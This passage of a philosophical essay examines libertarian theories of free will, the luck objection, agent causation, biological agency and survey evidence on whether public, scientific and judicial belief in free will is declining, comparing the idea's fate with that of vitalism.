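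Balaguer focuses on "torn decisions," in which a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. People make such decisions about whether to have eggs or cereal, and occasionally whether to take a good job in a city they dislike. His definition excludes the arbitrary movements in Libet's and Soon's experiments, since nobody feels torn between options that are more or less indistinguishable.

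Libertarians need indeterminacy that matters to the decision and makes it more the person's own. Balaguer imagines people whose desires settle each choice with a probability of at least 0.9999999. Their decisions are undetermined, but the tiny chance of a different outcome contributes nothing to their freedom.

Nobody knows how to test for this. The "noise" in models of decisions isn't evidence of indeterminism, because it stands for anything the model leaves out, including deterministic processes too small or too numerous to follow. A brain could be as noisy as Schurger's model requires even if the world were fully deterministic.

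Balaguer's view isn't a form of vitalism, though it could well be false. He assumes that decisions are neural events, so he would not object to a complete mechanistic explanation of them if it included chance at the right point.

### A thousand replays

Even if the right kind of indeterminism exists, it may not help the libertarian. Suppose that John's choice is undetermined and that God replays it 1,000 times, returning every particle to the same state just before the decision. John steals the money in 600 replays and decides against it in the other 400. It is unclear what he contributed to the outcome.

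He seems to have determined the odds. If he had cared less about the poor, he might have stolen the money 900 times. But his needs, qualms and thoughts are the same in all 1,000 replays, so none of them explains why a particular replay is one of the 600. Whether he steals the money this time looks like luck. Van Inwagen made this argument using the example of Alice, who must choose between lying and telling the truth.

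McCall and Lowe reply that van Inwagen attaches the indeterminism to the single act of choosing, when it belongs in the process that leads up to it. This makes the decision look less like the toss of a coin. But God could start the replays earlier, when John first sees the poor box, and the same question would arise about how his deliberation goes.

Kane gives a more specific answer, denying that the same deliberation could end in either of two choices. On his account, John's effort to choose to steal succeeds in 600 replays, and in the other 400 he makes no choice at that moment. He may then think about the people who need the money and later decide not to steal it, but by then his reasoning has changed, and the new reasoning explains the new choice. Whatever John chooses, he chooses on purpose and for reasons he accepts at the time.

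This is a real improvement, but luck remains, now in whether John's effort succeeds. Suppose that John thinks again in all 400 of those replays and ends up honest. There are again 600 thieves and 400 honest men, and they first differ when an effort succeeds in one group and fails in the other. Nothing in John explains that difference, because the effort was the same.

Kane thinks people can be responsible for succeeding even when they might have failed. In an example from his earlier work, a man brings his arm down on a glass table, meaning to break it, and whether the glass will break is undetermined. If it does, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance. That seems right, but he would deserve much the same blame if the glass had held, because he had already decided to hit it. John, by contrast, hasn't decided yet. If people judge him only by his effort, the 400 are as guilty as the 600,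 and if they judge him by his final choice, his guilt depends partly on luck.

A compatibilist can also point out that John's purposes and efforts could exist in a deterministic world. Kane answers that they would then result from events before John was born. In Kane's version, nothing outside John determines which motive he acts on. This may be worth wanting, but it gives John no more control over the result.

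### The agent as a cause

Believers in agent causation want the person, not chance among events, to determine what the person chooses. In *Persons and Causes* (2000), the philosopher Timothy O'Connor argues that a human being can directly cause an intention to form. In his view, reasons make some choices more likely than others, but the person causes the choice.

Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), extends a similar idea to many other animals. A cat on a wall may jump down now, jump later or stay there, and she thinks the cat settles which. If determinism were true, the state of the world long before the cat was born would already have settled it, and the cat would be only a place where events occur. Since cats and people plainly do act, she concludes that determinism is false. Her reply to the luck objection is close to Kane's. A person with excellent reasons to do something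 doesn't need to have been able to decide against it, but only to have been able to refrain from acting at that moment.

Balaguer's complaint about Alpha Centauri applies here too. It would be surprising if watching cats could refute a claim about physics. Steward thinks physicists never established determinism, which is fair, but this leaves the question open and doesn't show that the cat settles anything in her sense.

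The odds also pose a problem. Suppose the physical state of John's brain gives him a 60% chance of stealing. In 1,000 replays he should steal about 600 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15, so nearly every set of 1,000 replays would contain between 550 and 650 thefts. If John has a power that his physical state does not govern, it is hard to see why the totals should stay within this range. If they do, his power makes no difference to how often he steals. If they don't, something is changing the chances that physical causes had fixed, and causal closure is false.

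The philosopher Philip Goff makes a similar objection in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, using the example of watering a dragon tree called Susan. He says that if watering Susan is really up to him, in the sense that incompatibilists want, then physics can't fix how likely he is to do it. He considers fixed odds "no less constraining" than determinism. That is an exaggeration, since fixed odds leave both outcomes possible, but the objection is a serious difficulty for anyone who believes in agent causation.

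O'Connor is willing to say that the physics of the parts doesn't fix everything a person does. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* offers a less drastic solution, arguing that non-physical mental events are consistent with any plausible version of closure. For example, earlier physical events might cause a mental event, which then helps to cause a movement. But if the earlier events guarantee the mental event, the theory preserves closure by giving up the freedom that libertarians want.

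### Is a causally basic agent an entelechy?

An agent of this kind sounds much like Driesch's entelechy. Both are supposed to determine what the parts leave undetermined, and both conflict with the causal closure of the physical world, at least if the agent is as O'Connor describes it.

O'Connor replies that his account adds no new thing to the world. His agent is a human being, who has mass and a location, whereas entelechy was not in space. He thinks the power to choose comes from the way the brain is organised, so it should appear wherever matter has the right organisation and vanish when that organisation breaks down. Steward similarly identifies the agent with the whole animal, such as a cat, rather than with something inside that steers it. She thinks a whole can affect its parts without being anything over and above an organised body.

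C. D. Broad distinguished two kinds of vitalism in 1925. Substantial vitalists such as Driesch believed that living things contain a special component, which Driesch called an entelechy. Emergent vitalists believed only that when matter is organised in certain ways, nobody could have deduced its behaviour from how its parts behave in other arrangements. Broad preferred emergent vitalism. O'Connor's theory is closer to this view than to Driesch's, so O'Connor can fairly deny that he believes in an entelechy.

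This is not very reassuring, because emergent vitalism didn't do well either. Broad thought chemical compounds were emergent too, and that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. Within a few years physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds, and molecular biologists later did much the same for heredity. Carnap's complaint about entelechy also applies to O'Connor, who gives no law that a neuroscientist could use to work out which brains have the power or how much it changes what their neurons do.

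Driesch, however, inferred entelechy from embryos he couldn't otherwise explain, while believers in agent causation start largely from their experience of acting and from the thought that people are responsible for what they do. A better theory of neurons would not remove these reasons the way a better theory of embryos removed Driesch's. But it could show that the experience is misleading, and a theory that explained every movement without agent causation would leave O'Connor's agent in the same position as entelechy.

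### Choices without odds

The problem of fixed odds would not arise if a choice had no odds. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, explores this possibility without endorsing it. He separates "free will", which concerns whether a decision was really yours, from "freedom", which concerns whether anything outside you could have predicted it. Scientists can investigate freedom, but he thinks they can't settle the question of free will, because a sceptic could always attribute the decision to God or to an impersonating demon.

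Ordinary randomness isn't enough for what Aaronson calls freedom. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probability exactly, and he considers such an atom as mechanical as a clock. He is interested in what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which there is no reliable way even to assign a probability. Even the weather may not qualify, since it rains about 70% of the time when forecasters give a 70% chance of rain.

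Aaronson suggests that this kind of uncertainty might come from the initial state of the universe, while the laws of nature stay perfectly mechanical. Some quantum states, which he calls freebits, could have survived undisturbed since then, and a brain might amplify them into differences in what a person does. Nobody could find out what these states are in advance, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly and measuring it generally disturbs it.

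If brains work this way, there is no fact that John would steal in about 600 of 1,000 replays, or at least none that anyone could find out. This would answer Goff's objection about odds, but it wouldn't show that John was the source of his choice. Aaronson regards this sort of unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient for free will.

Aaronson states unusually clearly what would refute his freebit picture. It would be false if outside observers could predict human brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator, getting the probabilities right without destroying the brain. Driesch never offered a test like this. Nobody can perform Aaronson's test yet, and he remains sceptical of his own idea.

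He also quotes a 1932 lecture in which the physicist Niels Bohr raised a similar possibility about life. Bohr said that tracing every atom in an animal would probably kill it, so the organism may have just enough freedom "to hide its ultimate secrets from us". Bohr may have been right that the tracing would be fatal, but biologists explained heredity and metabolism without doing it. Neuroscientists might likewise explain how people decide without being able to predict what a particular person will do.

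### A whole and not a bag of chemicals

Cashmore wrote that living systems are "nothing more than a bag of chemicals". William Carroll, an Aquinas specialist at Oxford, replied in Public Discourse that Aristotle would have called a bag of chemicals a heap, and that a heap isn't alive. Carroll says an organism is a single thing whose form makes it the kind of thing it is. A living thing's form is its soul, but he says the soul is not a separate entity, so he denies that his view is dualism or vitalism. On this account, the whole human being chooses, and there is no need to look for a part that does the choosing.

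Carroll is right that an organism is more than a bag of chemicals. Bourrat and Barron (2026) make a similar point in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, where they compare an organism with a soup of the same lipids, proteins and nucleotides. The organism can maintain itself and reproduce but the soup can't, a difference Cashmore would hardly deny.

If form is the organisation of the parts, Carroll's view resembles the modest vitalism of Montpellier, and a biologist can accept it without believing in free will. But he also writes that form is "a cause in its own right" and not an effect of material causes. If form in this sense affects what the body does, it faces the same closure objection as O'Connor's agent. If it doesn't, it doesn't help to show that Ted could have left the beer.

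Carroll doesn't think experiments could settle the matter. He treats human freedom as a starting point for ethics that people recognise rather than prove. This protects his position from neuroscience, but gives someone who doesn't already recognise human freedom very little reason to accept it.

### Flies, noise and control

Several biologists have looked for the beginnings of free will in much simpler animals. In 2007 a team that included Björn Brembs glued fruit flies to small hooks inside a featureless white drum and measured their attempts to turn. The flies kept turning even though they had nothing to react to. The timing of the turns had a more complicated structure than the team's random models could produce, which suggests that the flies' brains generate the variation themselves and that it is not simply noise in the nervous system.

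Brembs thinks this ability is useful because predictable animals get eaten. The tentacled snake twitches its body on one side of a fish, and the fish's escape reflex often sends it straight towards the snake's mouth. A fish that varied its escape would be harder to catch. He thinks free will is a biological trait of this kind, which animals have to different degrees. Cashmore said that people have no more free will than a fly, meaning that they have none, but Brembs thinks flies have some.

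The experiment shows that flies act without a stimulus, but it doesn't show that their behaviour is undetermined, because a deterministic system can also produce irregular patterns with this kind of structure. Brembs can explain why unpredictability is useful without indeterminism, since a snake can't exploit a pattern it can't detect. Libertarians can cite his experiment, but Brembs himself has given up the metaphysical idea of free will.

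Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, goes further in *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that low-level physics doesn't fully determine what happens in a brain, and that organisms have evolved to make use of this. Neurons are noisy, and noise can help an animal break a tie or come up with something new to do. The animal as a whole then selects among the possibilities according to its goals and what it has learned. Like List, he thinks the exact pattern of firing matters less than what it means to the rest of the brain.

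In *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025), Mitchell, Henry Potter and the physicist George Ellis reject the idea that the world is deterministic except for occasional random events. They hold that the present state of a physical system is not perfectly definite, so its future is always open. Physicists disagree about this, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), Potter draws on thermodynamics and systems biology to set out eight criteria for a form of agent causation that he calls "entirely non-mysterious".

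Mitchell criticises Sapolsky for assuming that a person's beliefs, desires and other mental states completely determine what they will do. Mitchell writes that on Sapolsky's view "we have so much control that we end up with no choice". Mitchell is right that there is no evidence for complete determination, but there is also no evidence that the person controls whatever those states leave open.

*The Disutility of Indeterminism* raises a related objection. Potter and Mitchell say that an organism gains control by constraining the indeterminism in its parts. If so, control seems to consist in limiting chance, and it isn't clear why an animal with no indeterminism in its parts would be any less responsible. Mitchell can answer that an animal with no open options has nothing to choose between. Compatibilists deny this, so his biology doesn't settle the old disagreement about what it means to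 have an option.

### A concept without a research programme?

Mitchell describes agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, and he thinks all living things have it to some degree. In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh argued that agency could fill gaps in explanations that focus on genes. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) replied that agency is "a concept without a research program".

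DiFrisco and Gawne think natural selection explains why organisms seem to have goals. An animal looks for food because its ancestors left more offspring by doing so. Crediting it with a separate capacity to pursue goals explains nothing unless researchers can identify the goal independently of what the animal ends up doing. Multicellular organisms reliably die, for instance, but nobody supposes that death is their goal. They also point out that experimenters can alter a protein, a temperature or a behaviour and see what changes, but can't alter "the organism as a whole" while leaving its parts alone. Biologists learn how a wound heals by studying the signals between cells, and saying that the organism wanted to heal adds nothing to that explanation.

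The critics regard agency of this kind as an empty explanation, like the vital force, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026). Sultan told the magazine that there is nothing "spooky" about her view and that agency is the physical outcome of natural processes. The science writer Philip Ball gives a fuller defence in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He says the critics have made a category error, because agency is a phenomenon to explain, not a rival explanation. Photosynthesis also consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, and nobody thinks the word is useless for that reason. He adds that a hare's tendency to run from foxes may be an adaptation, but we can't predict from this whether the hare will turn left or right. That depends on the ground, how tired the hare is and what it has learned, and a theory of agency would explain how the hare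 combines these factors.

Ball's reply answers the charge of vitalism. He says that agency has mechanisms and requires no élan vital, and he expects biologists to reduce it to those mechanisms, as they did with metabolism. His reply is weaker against the charge that there is no research programme, because he describes what a theory of agency should do but doesn't have one. Quanta Magazine concedes that no proper theory exists yet, and Potter suggests there that researchers start by finding ways to measure agency. *Mind Everywhere* claims more, arguing that treating biological systems as pursuing goals already leads to experiments that other approaches can't adequately explain or extend.

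Bourrat and Barron take a position between the two sides. They propose testing whether something could survive and reproduce if moved at random within its normal surroundings. A free-living cell usually could, and so could an ant colony, but a single human gene could not. Things that pass are candidates for having goals, but only in a weak sense. Bourrat and Barron think explanations in terms of goals can be short and suggest hypotheses but may leave out important details. This seems sensible, and it makes agency a useful way of describing organisms without implying that it is a power physiologists have overlooked.

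Potter doesn't want to apply the idea of agency everywhere. Some biologists now say that developing organisms purposefully control their own development, which is close to what Driesch believed about sea urchins. Potter argues that the evidence doesn't support this claim if it is taken literally.

DiFrisco and Gawne allow that human beings have goals and make choices, so even if they are right about bacteria, they have not refuted human free will. Ball's defence of agency does not establish libertarian free will either. If biologists one day explain exactly why a hare turned left, the hare will still be an agent in Ball's sense, whether or not it could have turned right.

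## Whether people are giving up belief in free will

Surveys can help to answer whether people are losing their belief in free will, though philosophers may never agree on whether Ted could have left the beer. Greene and Cohen predicted in 2004 that neuroscience would undermine this belief, and Cashmore thought in 2010 that biologists should already have dropped it. More than twenty years after Greene and Cohen's paper, it is reasonable to look for early signs of a decline.

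The signs that people are giving up belief in free will depend on what they think free will is. Neuroscience could much more easily discredit the idea of a soul that intervenes in the brain than the idea that people can choose without anyone forcing them.

### What people say free will is

Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies of the ordinary concept of free will, with 10,176 participants, most of them in the United States. The psychologists Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle ran some of the most direct studies. In 2010 they asked 180 students to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. About 65% mentioned making a choice, 33% doing what one wants, and 29% being free of constraints. The students hardly mentioned souls or uncaused causes. In 2014 Monroe and Malle asked 39 people what abilities an organism or a robot would need to have free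 will. The ability to choose came up in 81% of the answers and a soul in 28%.

Souls seem more important to people's idea of free will when researchers ask about them directly. When David Wisniewski and colleagues surveyed 900 Americans and 900 Singaporeans, 77% and 83% respectively said that free will requires an immaterial soul. But Nahmias and Thompson found that only 30% of 330 Americans agreed that people would lack free will if they turned out to have no such soul, and about a third were neutral. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but many people probably have no settled view. In Wisniewski's survey, 86% of the Americans and 92% of the Singaporeans accepted both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will.

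In a 2018 study by Andrew Vonasch and colleagues, participants thought that someone without a soul would have less free will, mostly because they thought such a person would be worse at making conscious decisions. This accounted for 83% of the effect, and lacking a soul made no significant difference beyond it. If this is right, the soul plays much the same part in people's thinking about choice as the vital force once played in biologists' thinking about life. People could stop believing in the soul and still believe in free will, provided they came to believe that a brain can make conscious decisions without one.

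### Jeremy Hall and Universe A

It is harder to find out what people think about determinism. In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) noticed in early trials that people tend to define "determinism" as the opposite of free will, so they avoided the word. They asked students to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world in 2150. From this it deduces that Jeremy Hall, who won't be born for another twenty years, will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does.

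Most of the students thought this was impossible. When they supposed it was true, 76% said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. Among students who read instead that he saved a child from a fire, 68% said he did so freely, as did 79% of those who read that he went jogging. When asked about responsibility, 83% blamed him for the robbery and 88% praised him for the rescue. Yet 62% said he could not have chosen to leave the child in the fire, so some of them apparently thought that a person can act freely without being able to choose otherwise.

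Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked a different question and got the opposite result. They described a Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. Over 90% of the students they asked thought our universe is more like B. When asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no.

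Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. This time 72% said he was fully responsible. In a shorter version, in which Bill stabs his family, 50% said so. Nichols and Knobe concluded that most people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but that anger at someone like Bill overrides it.

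Emotion can't be the whole explanation, because jogging provokes little emotion, yet 79% of Nahmias's students said that Jeremy jogged freely. The two stories also describe determinism differently. The supercomputer only predicts what Jeremy does, whereas John's decision "had to happen". How a story describes the mind may also matter more than the word "determinism". In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, Nahmias argues that mechanistic descriptions of people worry the public more than determinism does. This would support Greene and Cohen's forecast, since neuroscientists routinely describe people mechanistically.

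Both sides may also have been measuring misunderstandings of determinism. In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis reran both kinds of story with extra questions. Some participants thought that what John wants has no effect on what he does in Universe A. Some thought he would have eaten the fries no matter what he tried to do. Others thought he could have chosen differently even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same. Determinism implies none of these things and rules out the last. Of 585 participants, 81% made at least one such mistake.

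That figure may be too high, because philosophers disagree on some of the questions. One statement was that John could have decided against the fries although his decision was "completely caused". List, who understands determinism well, would agree with this. Another was that it is not up to John whether he eats them, which many incompatibilists would accept. Even so, we can't tell from the surveys whether the public is compatibilist. Cashmore's argument depends on most people defining free will as something beyond genes, environment and chance, and the evidence for that is poor.

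Nahmias and Thompson came closest to testing Greene and Cohen's idea that people would stop believing in free will if they could watch a brain make a decision. They gave a class of students a story about Jill, whose brain-scanning cap lets neuroscientists predict her every decision, and analysed 122 responses. About 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 12% agreed that people would lack free will if such a cap existed. In their larger American sample, 74% thought people could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws that govern human behaviour. Monroe and Malle found that 74% of students were unconvinced when told that neuroscientists consider free will an illusion. The students' most common reply was that people can still make choices.

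This is weak evidence against the forecast. Greene and Cohen were thinking of jurors who had grown up with films of brains at work, and a paragraph about an imaginary cap is a poor substitute for that experience.

### Trying to weaken the belief

In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people who lose some of their belief in free will are more likely to cheat. They gave thirty students a passage from Francis Crick's book *The Astonishing Hypothesis*. Half read an argument against free will, and the rest read a passage that didn't mention it. The students then did twenty sums on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make it show each answer unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it. Those who had read the argument against free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with 9.67 times for the others.

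Many people concluded from this that scientists should be careful about what they tell the public. But when Rolf Zwaan's laboratory repeated the experiment, the students who had read the argument cheated slightly less than the others (4.53 times compared with 5.97), a difference that could be due to chance. *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) quotes Zwaan's figures. Vohs and Schooler had also found a correlation of 0.53 between cheating and scores on a free will questionnaire, whereas Zwaan found one of 0.03.

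FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three failed replications of the 2008 study, but two of them are the same project. Its researchers suspected that earlier participants had found Crick's argument too hard to follow. They tested 621 people and gave some an easier text and a more reliable questionnaire, but these changes made no difference to the result.

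Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, pooled 145 experiments of this kind, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022). They expressed each effect as *g*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Small studies are more likely to be published when they happen to find large effects, so they also estimated the effects after correcting for this bias.

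| Outcome | Effect, *g* | 95% interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.33 to −0.31 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Severity of punishment | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

So experimenters can weaken the belief, but not by much. An effect of −0.29 means the average person who read or watched something against free will ended up with a weaker belief than about 61% of the comparison group. A text alone had an effect of only −0.18. The effect was also smaller when participants filled in the questionnaire at the end of the session rather than immediately, which suggests it was already wearing off.

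The zeros in the last column are less certain than they look, because few experiments measured cheating, conformity or punishment. Another test by the same authors found no clear evidence either for or against effects on behaviour. An experiment that slightly weakens a belief for half an hour also cannot show what would happen to people who gave it up for life. Still, there is no good evidence that telling people they lack free will makes them dishonest or more merciful.

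### How many people believe in it

In the PhilPapers survey of 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers, mostly in the English-speaking world, for their views on free will. About 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 14% libertarianism and 12% the view that there is no free will. In 2020 they asked a larger and broader group. Compatibilism again got 59%, libertarianism 19% and the denial of free will 11%. The two groups were not strictly comparable, so the small changes may mean little, but philosophers clearly did not give up belief in free will in large numbers over those eleven years.

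Cashmore accused evolutionary biologists of clinging to vitalism, and he was right about how many of them believe in free will. In 2003, Gregory Graffin and William Provine asked 149 eminent evolutionary biologists to choose between two statements. Both said that heredity and environment determine all organisms, but one added that humans still have free will and the other that they don't. Of the biologists, 79% chose the first and 14% the second. Provine, who didn't believe in free will, was surprised. He and Graffin suspected that the biologists just meant that people make choices. If so, most of them were closer to compatibilism than to vitalism, since they accepted that heredity and environment determine what people do.

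*Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* (Solum, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 Norwegians, 115 Swedes and 115 Britons from the general public. Each answered five questions on free will, five on determinism and five on whether the mind or soul is distinct from the body. Scores on each set could range from 5 to 35, with a midpoint of 20.

| | Free will | Determinism | Distinct mind or soul |
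|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23.7 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| Sweden | 23.0 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Norway | 21.3 | 13.4 | 17.3 |

All three groups leaned mildly towards free will and away from determinism, although 78% of the participants said they were not religious. The Swedes and Norwegians were on average slightly sceptical about a separate soul and still believed in free will, so people outside the laboratory can also hold one belief without the other. Belief in free will differed statistically significantly between Britons and Norwegians, but not between Britons and Swedes. Swedish legislators had dropped the notion of accountability in the twentieth century, but this doesn't seem to have left Swedes with much less belief in free will than Britons. The participants were mostly volunteers from an online research panel and may not be typical of their countries.

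None of these studies of the public repeats an earlier one on a comparable sample, so they can't show whether belief is rising or falling. American students in a 2008 study scored 79% of the maximum on one questionnaire, and the Europeans in 2026 scored 65% on another, but the questions and the countries were different, so the lower score doesn't show a decline. The World Values Survey has repeated a related question since the 1980s, asking people in many countries how much free choice and control they feel they have over their lives. By 2007 the average had risen in most of the countries with a long enough record. But the question is about people's circumstances, so someone who has escaped from poverty may give a higher answer without having changed their mind about determinism.

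### What has happened in the courts

The first of Greene and Cohen's two predictions about the law was that existing law could accommodate whatever neuroscientists discovered, and so far it has. The legal scholar Nita Farahany counted 1,585 American judicial opinions between 2005 and 2012 that discussed neurobiological evidence offered by criminal defendants. The defendants generally used it for purposes the law already recognised, such as arguing that they were unfit to stand trial or deserved a lighter sentence. In 2010 the Supreme Court referred to brain science when it banned life sentences without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone. The justices reasoned that teenagers are less to blame than adults, which assumes that adults can be to blame.

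The second prediction was that people would stop punishing offenders because they deserve it. There is little sign of this among judges. In 2012 Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery gave 181 American judges the imaginary case of a psychopath convicted of a violent assault. Some of the judges also read an expert's explanation of the biological causes of psychopathy. Those judges gave him an average of 12.8 years, compared with 13.9 from the others. The difference is in the direction that Greene and Cohen would expect, but a judge who had given up on desert would reduce the sentence by more than that. In a study published in 2021, Genschow and colleagues had professional judges read arguments against free will. The judges' belief in free will fell, but the sentences they recommended did not.

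Belief in free will does go together with harsher punishment. Solum and colleagues asked participants about a healthcare worker who murders an elderly man in his care after an argument over a card game. Those with a stronger belief in free will wanted a more severe punishment. The participants were then told to suppose that the murderer had completed a two-year rehabilitation programme that had certainly worked. Five extra points on the free will scale roughly tripled the odds that someone would choose the maximum punishment over immediate release. Concern for public safety can hardly explain choosing the maximum punishment, unless the participants doubted that the programme had worked.

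This association does not show that weakening belief in free will would soften punishment, and the pooled experiments found no reliable effect of that kind. Political outlook might influence both this belief and the wish to punish, as right-leaning participants believed more strongly in free will. Some psychologists think the wish to punish comes first and people believe in free will partly to justify it, though attempts to replicate the evidence for this have had mixed results. Participants' views on free will, determinism and the soul together explained only about 9% of the variation in how severely they wanted to punish him.

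Campaigners for a different system agree that courts have barely changed. Logan and Prescott (2025), in *The Big Minority View*, complain that judges still assume free will and that evidence of mental illness does very little to reduce sentences. They quote a 1937 Supreme Court opinion calling freedom of the will "a working hypothesis". Logan, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the prescientific frameworks of criminal justice*, say that Western courts have given the behavioural sciences only a marginal role. These writers are advocates, but they would presumably have liked to report more progress.

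Both papers propose a public health model of crime. A person with a dangerous infection may have to go into quarantine, although nobody thinks they deserve it. The authorities should make the quarantine as comfortable as they can, end it when the danger is over, and try to prevent further infections. Advocates such as Gregg Caruso would treat dangerous offenders the same way and put much more effort into reducing the causes of crime, such as poverty and childhood abuse. On this model, the rehabilitated murderer in Solum's study should go free at once. Many people will find that hard to accept. Norwegians and Britons did not differ significantly on what should happen to him.

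The proposal does not depend on recent neuroscience. The American lawyer Clarence Darrow, who thought free will was a harmful assumption, wrote in 1928 that society might one day isolate criminals "as we isolate the typhoid patient of today". Prisons can also be made gentler without people rejecting free will. Norway has no life sentences and tries to make prison resemble life outside, but its law still treats offenders as responsible. Sweden, whose legal tradition is more deterministic, has recently become more punitive, perhaps because of public concern about gang violence.

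Greene and Cohen set no date for the change they expected, so they could still be right. But if it has started, it is too small for these studies to detect.

### The pace of vitalism

Slow change in public belief would not be enough to show that the idea of free will is going to last. Specialists gave up vitalism first, and by the 1930s even the organicists had rejected it, but it lasted much longer in popular medicine. Samuel Hahnemann, the founder of homeopathy, thought of illness as a disturbance of the vital force, and Daniel David Palmer, the founder of chiropractic, believed that an "innate intelligence" runs the body. Some homeopaths and chiropractors still teach these ideas.

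More than forty years after Libet's experiment, surveys do not show philosophers and scientists giving up free will well ahead of jurors and voters, as they should be if it were following the course of vitalism. Only about one philosopher in nine denies free will, and only about one in seven of the biologists surveyed by Graffin and Provine did. Most philosophers do reject libertarian free will, the only kind that could resemble a vital force. But most already rejected it in 2009, and the 2020 survey gives no sign that its remaining support is disappearing.
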